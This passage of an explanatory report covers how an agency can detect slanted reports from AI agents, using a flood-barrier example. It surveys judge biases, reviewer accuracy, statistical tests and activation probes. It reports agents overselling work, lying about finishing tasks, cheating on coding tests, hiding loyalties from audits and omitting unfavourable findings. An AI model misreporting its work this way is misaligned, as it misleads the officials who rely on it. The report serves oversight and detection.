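A simpler check is to see what the agent concludes when there is nothing to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, 2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys all relationships between them. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as column names or a leading remark in the question.

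The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the answers on real and shuffled data, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The agent passes if the coefficient is below 0.2. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both.

The remaining dataset, on Californian schools, passed the first check and failed the second. The agent leaned towards yes, with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28, so its answers weren't clearly different from those it gave to noise. The researchers count six datasets without good support for a yes, but in the five that failed both checks the agent's average answer was already no, so there the checks guard mainly against a single lucky run. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

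The agency could shuffle the records of which towns have the contractor's barriers, then run its agent again with the official's original wording. If the agent still reports that the barriers work, its first report is weak evidence about them. If it finds no effect, the official has ruled out only the crudest slant. Miao and colleagues' personas differed two and a half times as much on the real data as on the shuffled data, so an agent may slant its analysis much more when the records contain real patterns to choose from.

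## How well reviewers spot a slanted report

An official often has only the finished report and can't see the agent's log or rerun the analysis. The official can read the report carefully, ask a colleague, or give it to an LLM judge.

Few studies measure how well people spot a slanted report. Fox and colleagues cite one in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, whereas LLM judges are especially bad at noticing omissions.

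In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), annotators named the correct slant in 75% of articles, but the researchers had told the models to write from a particular political or economic position, which tends to make an article's side obvious. Slant is harder to see when each choice behind it is defensible, which is why 86% of the analyses by agents with opposing beliefs passed review in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at spotting deliberately skewed AI-safety research, and that the best models did somewhat better.

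### Sound and flawed versions of the same study

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need texts whose faults they already know. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments, each with one sound version and one flawed version:

1. A model extracted the details of an experiment from a published paper and wrote them up as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long.
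2. A model planned a single flaw that would undermine the experiment, then edited the proposal to include it. The median edit changed only 2% of the text.
3. Further model calls checked that the original matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that a reader could find the flaw without the paper.
4. The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy.

In about a fifth of the pairs, the flaw was a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the thing under test. Other edits gave one method an unfair advantage, such as more tuning. The researchers chose flaws that made a study less valid, whether or not they favoured a particular conclusion, so the benchmark tests a skill that reviewers need to detect slant but doesn't directly test how well they detect it.

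Each model saw both proposals and picked the one it judged sounder, then did so again with the order swapped. It got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately.

When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound proposal first. Its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw in 85.5% of cases, so most of these successes weren't lucky guesses. Changing the order still made the model prefer the flawed proposal.

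The models also gave plausible reasons for their wrong choices. One noticed that a flawed design leaked information into the experiment, but praised the design for disclosing the leak. Another preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice. A third called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the designs were shown in one order, but said it addressed the problem perfectly when the order was reversed. An official who asks a judge about the flood-barrier report could similarly be told that the agent disclosed the overrun and that large public works often run over budget.

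The official has no sound version of the report to compare against, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the sound version scored higher. Opus 5 did best, with 68.8% correct (chance is 50%), and every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it saw both versions. This test is still easier than flagging a single report, because a model that gives the sound proposal 71 and the flawed one 70 counts as correct.

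Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Experts reviewed a sample of the pairs, from which the researchers estimate that 86% of all the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In most of the pairs they rejected, the experts saw the edit as a legitimate alternative or a matter of judgement. Removing easy pairs also lowered the scores. But an ordinary report can have several interacting weaknesses, with no matching version to show where they are. The study didn't measure how people would have scored, since the experts were checking the pairs and knew that each contained a tampered version.

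Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on 896 hard pairs of designs when the prompt said that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. An official should therefore ask whether the report accounts for every safety test, rather than whether it is "sound". Telling a judge that a report definitely contains a flaw is riskier, because the judge may then find one in a sound report. This test couldn't measure that risk because every pair contained a flaw.

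### Conclusions without their reasons

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, tested whether a reviewer notices when a report's conclusion has lost its support. They planted defects in 44 good reports from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. In 12 of these, they kept the conclusion, such as that an alert was harmless, and stated it confidently, but removed the assumptions and comparisons behind it and the explanation of how the evidence led to it. The other 32 had unverified or one-sided analysis, ignored the circumstances at the site, or gave the reader nothing to act on.

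The researchers compared two ways of using a language model as the reviewer. Both used a checklist based on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. With the simple method, the model rated the report on each item. The layered method added a pass that turned each item into specific points to confirm in that report, then combined both sets of ratings. For example, if a report blamed maintenance work for unusual network traffic, the model would check whether the report showed that the traffic occurred during the maintenance.

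| Planted defect | Simple checklist | Layered checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly identified | 16 | 29 |
| Partly identified | 15 | 9 |
| Missed | 13 | 6 |

The layered method at least partly identified 38 of the 44 defects (86%), including 10 of the 12 missing justifications. The simple method identified 31 (70%) and was much less likely to identify a defect clearly. In one report, the writer described the devices involved and their vulnerabilities, then concluded that the alert was no problem without explaining what had triggered it. The simple method rated this sufficient because the report covered the right topics.

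The study gives no false alarm rate, so an agency can't work out from the 86% how many sound reports the layered method would flag. The method may produce a lot of unnecessary criticism, since it commented only on items with low or middling scores and one practitioner said it overemphasised minor issues. Three practitioners rated the accuracy of its comments at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4 for the simple method, though they found its comments more useful overall. The researchers themselves also judged whether each comment matched the planted defect.

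A checklist like this could show that the flood-barrier agent never explained its high confidence. As with DECOR, the reviewer still needs the project file to learn that the barrier failed.

### Changing the wording of the question

A judge should give opposite answers to "is this report slanted?" and "is this report free of slant?". In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put paired questions like these to 14 LLM judges, asking whether answers were truthful, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical, and responses gave real help with a prohibited goal. The contradiction rate is the share of items on which a judge's two answers can't both be right.

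Averaged over the four tasks, the rate at which judges contradicted themselves ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest Llama model. Most of the larger models were below 9%. The Llama models leaned slightly towards "yes" and OpenAI's models slightly towards "no", so switching judges could change the number of flags even if the reports stayed the same. All 14 models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But if an agency checked 1,000 reports with a judge that contradicted itself at GPT-5's rate of 5.8%, it would get about 58 contradictory pairs of answers.

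Less obvious changes in wording also matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning, using ten questions and two judges. Switching prompts reversed the judge's majority preference in 5 of 20 cases. Some differences between prompts are random, since a judge may disagree with itself even when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how far agreement between reworded prompts falls below each judge's agreement with itself on the same prompt. Across 25 judges and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

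The problem can be small on simpler tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The ratings differed from human ones by an average of only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers consider LLM judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate, though they found that design choices can affect the results. Judging whether a long report gives a failed test enough weight is much less clear-cut than judging whether a sentence is toxic.

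The obvious remedy is to ask the question in both directions and send any report with contradictory answers to a person. This exposes a judge that says "yes" to everything, but it doesn't catch one that is consistently wrong or show why a judge contradicts itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes-or-no question ties the verdict to an answer word and to that word's position in the prompt. A judge may therefore contradict itself because it favours the word "no", or whichever option comes first. Varying the answer words and their order separately would help distinguish these causes.

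In *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, gave nine OpenAI models the same financial information presented positively or negatively, using 900 prompts per model. The models' evaluations changed with the presentation, and defining framing bias in the prompt did little to prevent this. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both perspectives helped most. For the flood-barrier report, an official could give the judge the bare overrun figure along with both "within expectations" and "a serious overrun", instead of warning it about loaded language.

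### Naming the author

Information about a text's author can also change a judge's verdict. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a named model or to a person, sometimes of a stated nationality.

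When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, about 6 points. On international politics, its agreement fell by about 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

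The four models, all now old, were rating how much they agreed with opinions, not looking for slant. An agency is also more likely to tell a judge that a report came from an AI agent or a senior analyst than to mention a nationality. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that most of the models agreed slightly less with statements when they were told another AI had written them.

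Removing the author's name takes almost no effort, and the high agreement without names supports doing it. The agency can test whether a name matters by running the judge with and without it, as the researchers recommend in a press release published by idw, a science news service. The agency should also hide earlier reviews. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges with and without information about a text's revisions and previous scores, and concluded that prior scores compromise a judge's independence.

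A report's writing style is still visible when its author's name is hidden. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI judge's assessments of comments on research papers with those of 45 scientists. The judge rejected 41 correct comments, 29 of them from people, and accepted 13 incorrect ones, 10 of them from AI reviewers. In one case it rejected a valid concern about limited data partly because the reviewer had written it informally. These figures are counts rather than rates, so they depend on how many comments came from each group. But they suggest that a smooth AI-written report could benefit from its style even when nobody tells the judge who wrote it.

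### Rubrics and mixed reviews

A fixed rubric makes a judge apply the same criteria to every report. Germani and Spitale suggest separate scores for evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, with a short explanation of each, so that the judge concentrates on the content instead of the source. Fox and colleagues found that models agreed much more about which clinical details mattered when they had a written rubric.

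Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Ebadian and colleagues tried rubrics written for each pair of proposals and fixed before scoring, but scoring one proposal at a time was still less accurate than comparing two. Both methods in Okada and colleagues' study used the same checklist, so the layered method's advantage came from applying it in more detail. A rubric for flood-barrier reports should therefore contain specific questions such as "what was the result of the latest safety test, and where is it recorded?", because a general item like "is the evidence sufficient?" leaves most of the judgement to the model.

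Human and AI reviewers also notice different problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analysed 271 data-analysis problems that human reviewers raised and four AI reviewers all missed. One recurring theme included whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, which is central to conclusion drift. The analysis covered only problems that people found, so it doesn't show that people were better overall.

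*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the reviewing committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they support using both AI and human reviewers. An official should write down their own concerns before reading the judge's, since a plausible but wrong explanation could influence them.

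### Twenty slanted reports in a thousand

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports and 20 are slanted. A reviewer, human or AI, catches 80% of the slanted reports and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags are right, or 14%, because sound reports outnumber slanted ones by 49 to 1.

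A flag is still informative, because a flagged report is about seven times as likely to be slanted as one picked at random. Before the review, the odds that a report was slanted were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, which is a probability of 2%. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. That gives odds of 8 to 49, which is the same 14%.

That is useful if the agency treats a flag as a reason to look further. Suppose comparing a report with its sources takes two hours and always reveals any slant. Checking the 114 flagged reports takes 228 hours and finds 16 slanted ones. Checking 114 reports picked at random would take just as long and find about two. Checking every report would take 2,000 hours and find only four more than checking the flagged ones.

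The same flags are a poor basis for automatically rejecting reports or accusing the people or models that wrote them, because six out of seven would be mistakes. They can usefully guide further checks only if the agency has time to follow them up. If staff start to ignore flags because most are wrong, they will miss the 16 correct ones too. Asking the reviewer to quote the passage behind each flag makes false alarms quicker to dismiss.

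A second reviewer can narrow the list. If another reviewer had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, both would flag about 13 of the 16 slanted reports and 10 of the 98 sound ones. More than half of the reports flagged twice would then be slanted, although the agency would miss seven slanted reports instead of four. Running the same judge twice would help much less, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes. A reviewer who reads the project file is more likely to make different mistakes.

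The agency also has to measure the false alarm rate on its own reports. If the reviewer flags 10 of 100 reports known to be sound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. With 20 slanted reports in 1,000, that means anywhere from 23% down to 9% of flags could be correct.

An unflagged report can still be slanted, though only 4 of the 886 unflagged reports are. If the reviewer sees only the finished text, those four may well include reports like the flood-barrier one, which look complete because the worst finding is missing. A random check of 50 unflagged reports would miss all four about 79% of the time. The agency would do better to prioritize unflagged reports where a wrong decision could cause the most harm, such as a recommendation about a flood barrier.

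## Patterns across many reports and the question of intent

Suppose a reviewer compares the flood-barrier report with the project file and confirms the slant. The official wants to know what to expect from the agent's other reports, and that depends on the cause. The agent may have made careless slips that happened to favour the contractor (chance). It may tend to favour incumbents, or whatever the client seems to want, on similar tasks (habit). Or someone may have told it to favour the contractor, or training may have given it a goal that the report served (purpose).

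### What a single report can show

One report rarely separates these causes, for four reasons:

1. It contains few errors with a clear direction. The flood-barrier report has only three, all favouring extension, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six that all point the same way.
2. Errors in one report often share a cause. If the agent misread the failed test as a pass, it had no failure to report, and the overrun and the complaint would have seemed minor beside a barrier that worked. The three errors then amount to one.
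3. Habit and purpose can produce the same text. An agent that softens all bad news and an agent with orders to protect this contractor could both write "within expectations".
4. Nobody knows how common each cause is, so the official has to start from a guess.

Suppose the official initially puts the probability of chance at 90%, habit at 9% and purpose at 1%. Suppose also that a habit or a purpose would always push errors towards extension, while chance would do so half the time. After three independent errors in that direction, the probabilities become 53%, 42% and 5%, with habit still nine times as likely as purpose. If the three errors share one cause, the probability of chance falls only to 82%.

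A single report can occasionally show whether the slant was intended, for instance if the agent writes that it left out the test results as instructed. Otherwise the official needs more reports. A series of reports on separate files contains more errors, so it can rule out chance. It is much less useful for distinguishing habit from intent, because both persist from one report to the next.

### How many errors a pattern takes

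A reviewer can list the errors in each report and score each one as helping or harming the contractor. If an unbiased writer errs in each direction half the time, the number of independent errors needed to detect a lean is roughly

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²,

where *p* is the share of errors that help the contractor. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lean if it exists.

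| Share of errors that help the contractor | Independent errors needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 80% | About 20 |

Collecting 194 errors takes 97 reports if each report contains two errors that the reviewer can score, and 970 if only one report in five contains such an error. An agency can therefore detect a strong lean fairly quickly, but it may never collect enough errors from a careful agent to detect a mild lean.

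The reviewer should work out from the files how omissions would split by chance, since the split isn't always even. The flood-barrier file has six findings for extension and four against, so an agent that dropped findings at random would drop a favourable one 60% of the time. If an agent's omissions split evenly instead, that would suggest a lean towards the contractor.

Scoring mistakes also raise the number of errors needed to detect a lean. If the reviewer gets the direction wrong 10% of the time at random, a 60% lean looks like 58%, and detecting it takes about 300 errors. Mistakes that aren't random are worse, since a reviewer who suspects the agent may score every doubtful case against it. Hiding the contractors' names would help.

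### Correlated errors, changing topics and new models

The calculation assumes independent errors. If each report contains *m* errors and any two in the same report have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With three errors per report and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so detecting a 60% lean takes about 390 errors from 130 reports instead of 194 errors from 65.

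Correlation between errors in different reports is a bigger problem. If many of the reports draw on one database that understates cost overruns, their errors will lean the same way, and the reviewer may blame the agent for a fault in the database. Even a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of errors would reduce 194 errors to the equivalent of about 18 independent ones, and adding more reports could never raise that above 20.

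Opposite leans can also cancel out. If an agent favours incumbents on construction contracts and disfavours them equally on software contracts, the pooled errors will split evenly. Testing each topic separately avoids this but requires 194 errors for each topic. An agency that tests 20 topics at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm even if the agent has no lean.

The developer may replace the model before the agency has collected 194 errors, which takes more than a year and a half at ten errors a month. If 60% of the old model's errors favored one side, and a replacement introduced halfway through makes errors that split evenly, then 55% of the combined errors favor that side, and the agency needs about 780 errors to detect the lean.

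The agency can create its own series of reports instead of waiting for one, by running one version of the agent on many files whose contents it knows. It can also swap the contractors' names. If the errors follow one name from file to file, a general preference for incumbents doesn't explain them. A clean result wouldn't rule out a hidden purpose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, can miss a narrow hidden loyalty.

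### Errors that line up without a plan

Reports can all mislead in the same direction even if no agent is pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers plan to have agents do much of this work, then combine the results into an overall safety assessment of the next model. The assessment estimates how likely that model is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper assumes that the research agents themselves aren't scheming, and argues as follows:

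1. A safety assessment depends on tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour once people are using it.
2. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers don't notice.
3. Uncertainty about one result is correlated with uncertainty about the others. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and research projects share assumptions and methods.
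4. Anyone who combines the results as if they were independent will be overconfident, even if every individual result is correct within its stated uncertainty.
5. Science usually corrects such errors through repeated trials, but here the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

The paper's example is ten research papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason, which would make them weaker evidence than they appear.

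The effect can be very large. Suppose an agency thinks a barrier design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and commissions ten reports. A report comes out favourable 90% of the time if the design is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. If the reports are independent and all ten are favourable, the chance that the design is unsafe is about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a faulty water-pressure table, which makes an unsafe design look as good as a safe one. If all ten are favourable, the chance that the design is unsafe is then 1 in 11.

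People make correlated errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, without good evidence. The paper argues that agents' errors will be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble human ones, but it doesn't measure how correlated those errors are. It cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. Those figures support only the part of the argument that says agents misreport hard work.

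Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view of some of this work in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Carlsmith argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some support, since its automated researchers worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. But the paper cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

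Basing an assessment on a few key papers may help, because it makes shared assumptions easier to trace. But if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Using several models may not remove the correlation either, because different models can have the same slant, as Amayuelas and colleagues found on immigration.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes a slant that many AI agents may share. In Greenblatt's experience, agents on difficult tasks oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers, occasionally even ones told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a reviewer accepts the writer's errors in this way, a second opinion adds little.

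Greenblatt doubts that this is deliberate sabotage and mostly blames training that rewards work for looking good when its quality is hard to check. The post relies mainly on one person's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually hard tasks, and newer models have replaced both. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but expected something similar to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

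### Reasoning records

An agent's reasoning record is the text it generates while working, before it writes the report. If the flood-barrier record contains a plan to leave out the test because the client wants extension, the official has strong evidence that the omission was deliberate. If the record lists the test as a pass, the agent more likely misread the result.

A record that contains neither is much weaker evidence. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gave models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models often picked the starred answer and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. In one model family, the rate of such responses rose from 51% in the 4-billion-parameter version to 78% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

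The researchers suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own choice, in which case it is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. An inaccurate explanation is therefore also weak evidence of intent. The model gave these explanations after its answer, when the user asked for them, so they are more like an agent's later account of its work than a record made along the way.

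Records made while a model works also have problems. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have repeatedly put training pressure on models' reasoning text by accident, and that models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning.

### Measuring a model's internal activations

As a model reads and writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict a label, such as whether a statement is false. Probes require access to the model's internals, so an agency can use them only with an open-weight model or with the developer's help.

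Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

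In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. Nobody could tell which one from the denials alone, but activation probes separated lies of this kind from honest denials with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Activations can therefore contain evidence about a model that its text lacks. But the probes are designed to detect knowing falsehoods, and the researchers explicitly exclude statements that are true but misleading. The flood-barrier report might contain no falsehoods for the probes to detect.

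Some researchers think it is enough to detect knowing falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the ability to knowingly claim something false as necessary for deception. Berger disagrees in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026), and tested the point with 97 questions that each had an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that wasn't false. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a model could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

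Berger trained one set of probes on bare true and false statements and another on the same kind of statements placed in short dialogues. The table gives the share of each type of answer that the probes flagged:

| Model and training | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
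| Mistral 7B, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Probes trained on bare statements missed roughly half of the misleading answers, and training on dialogues helped with all three models. The improved probes may partly be detecting that an answer doesn't address the question, as in the hippopotamus example, whereas a slanted report does address it. The models are also small, and Berger supplied the answers instead of having the models write them.

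Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds, including concealment and partial truth. A general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. All the tests used conversations and question answering.

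*AgentDecept* comes closer to the flood-barrier case, because its agents carry out office-style tasks and then report to the user. A probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive wording reached 0.943. But the combined test contained 39 deceptive runs, only two more than the test for false claims, so it provides almost no evidence about omissions. At a false alarm rate of 2% per neutral turn, the combined detector caught only 36% of the deceptive runs. The researchers also took the activations from a different model, which replayed the transcripts, so they couldn't measure what the model that wrote them had represented internally.

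None of these studies tested probes on long research reports. Length may make probes less reliable, because *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that they transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, describes omission and distorted reporting without a false claim as "still off the map". Its best detector with access to activations averaged 0.945, barely above the 0.926 of its best text-only detector.

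Probes can fail when the setting changes, even when they only have to detect plain lies. *Did you lie* reports that every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures. Researchers often train probes on examples where the true answer is also the one the task calls for, so a probe may learn to recognise the expected answer instead of the true one. If the official's request made extension the expected answer, such a probe could classify the slanted recommendation as honest.

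Follow-up questions may make it possible to use probes on omissions. The agency could ask the agent whether its report leaves out any failed test, then run a probe on the answer, which, unlike an omission, can be false. None of these studies tried this on slanted reports. The question is worth asking even without a probe, since Greenblatt found that agents that had quietly skipped part of a task usually admitted it when asked.

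### What knowing the intent would change

Knowing the cause would help the agency decide what to do about the agent, whom to hold responsible and what to expect next:

| Cause | Remedy | Who is responsible | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Add a check that the agent has read the file correctly | Whoever approved the report without such a check | Errors in either direction |
| Habit | Change the prompt or the model, and recheck reports on similar questions | The developer, and the agency that chose the agent | The same lean on similar tasks, probably including tests |
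| Purpose | Remove the instruction or stop using the agent, and recheck every report that affects the contractor | Whoever gave the instruction, or the developer if the goal came from training | A lean where the contractor's interests are at stake, perhaps absent in tests |

The agency can often act before it knows the cause. If errors keep favouring one contractor, it can take the agent off that contractor's files while it investigates. It needs much stronger evidence to accuse someone of giving the agent secret instructions. A run of one-sided errors or a high probe score would not be enough, and a record of the instruction would be far better evidence.

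The flood-barrier report needs correcting whether the agent misread the record, habitually softens bad news or had orders to protect the contractor. The barrier failed its test, and the official needs to know that before signing the extension.
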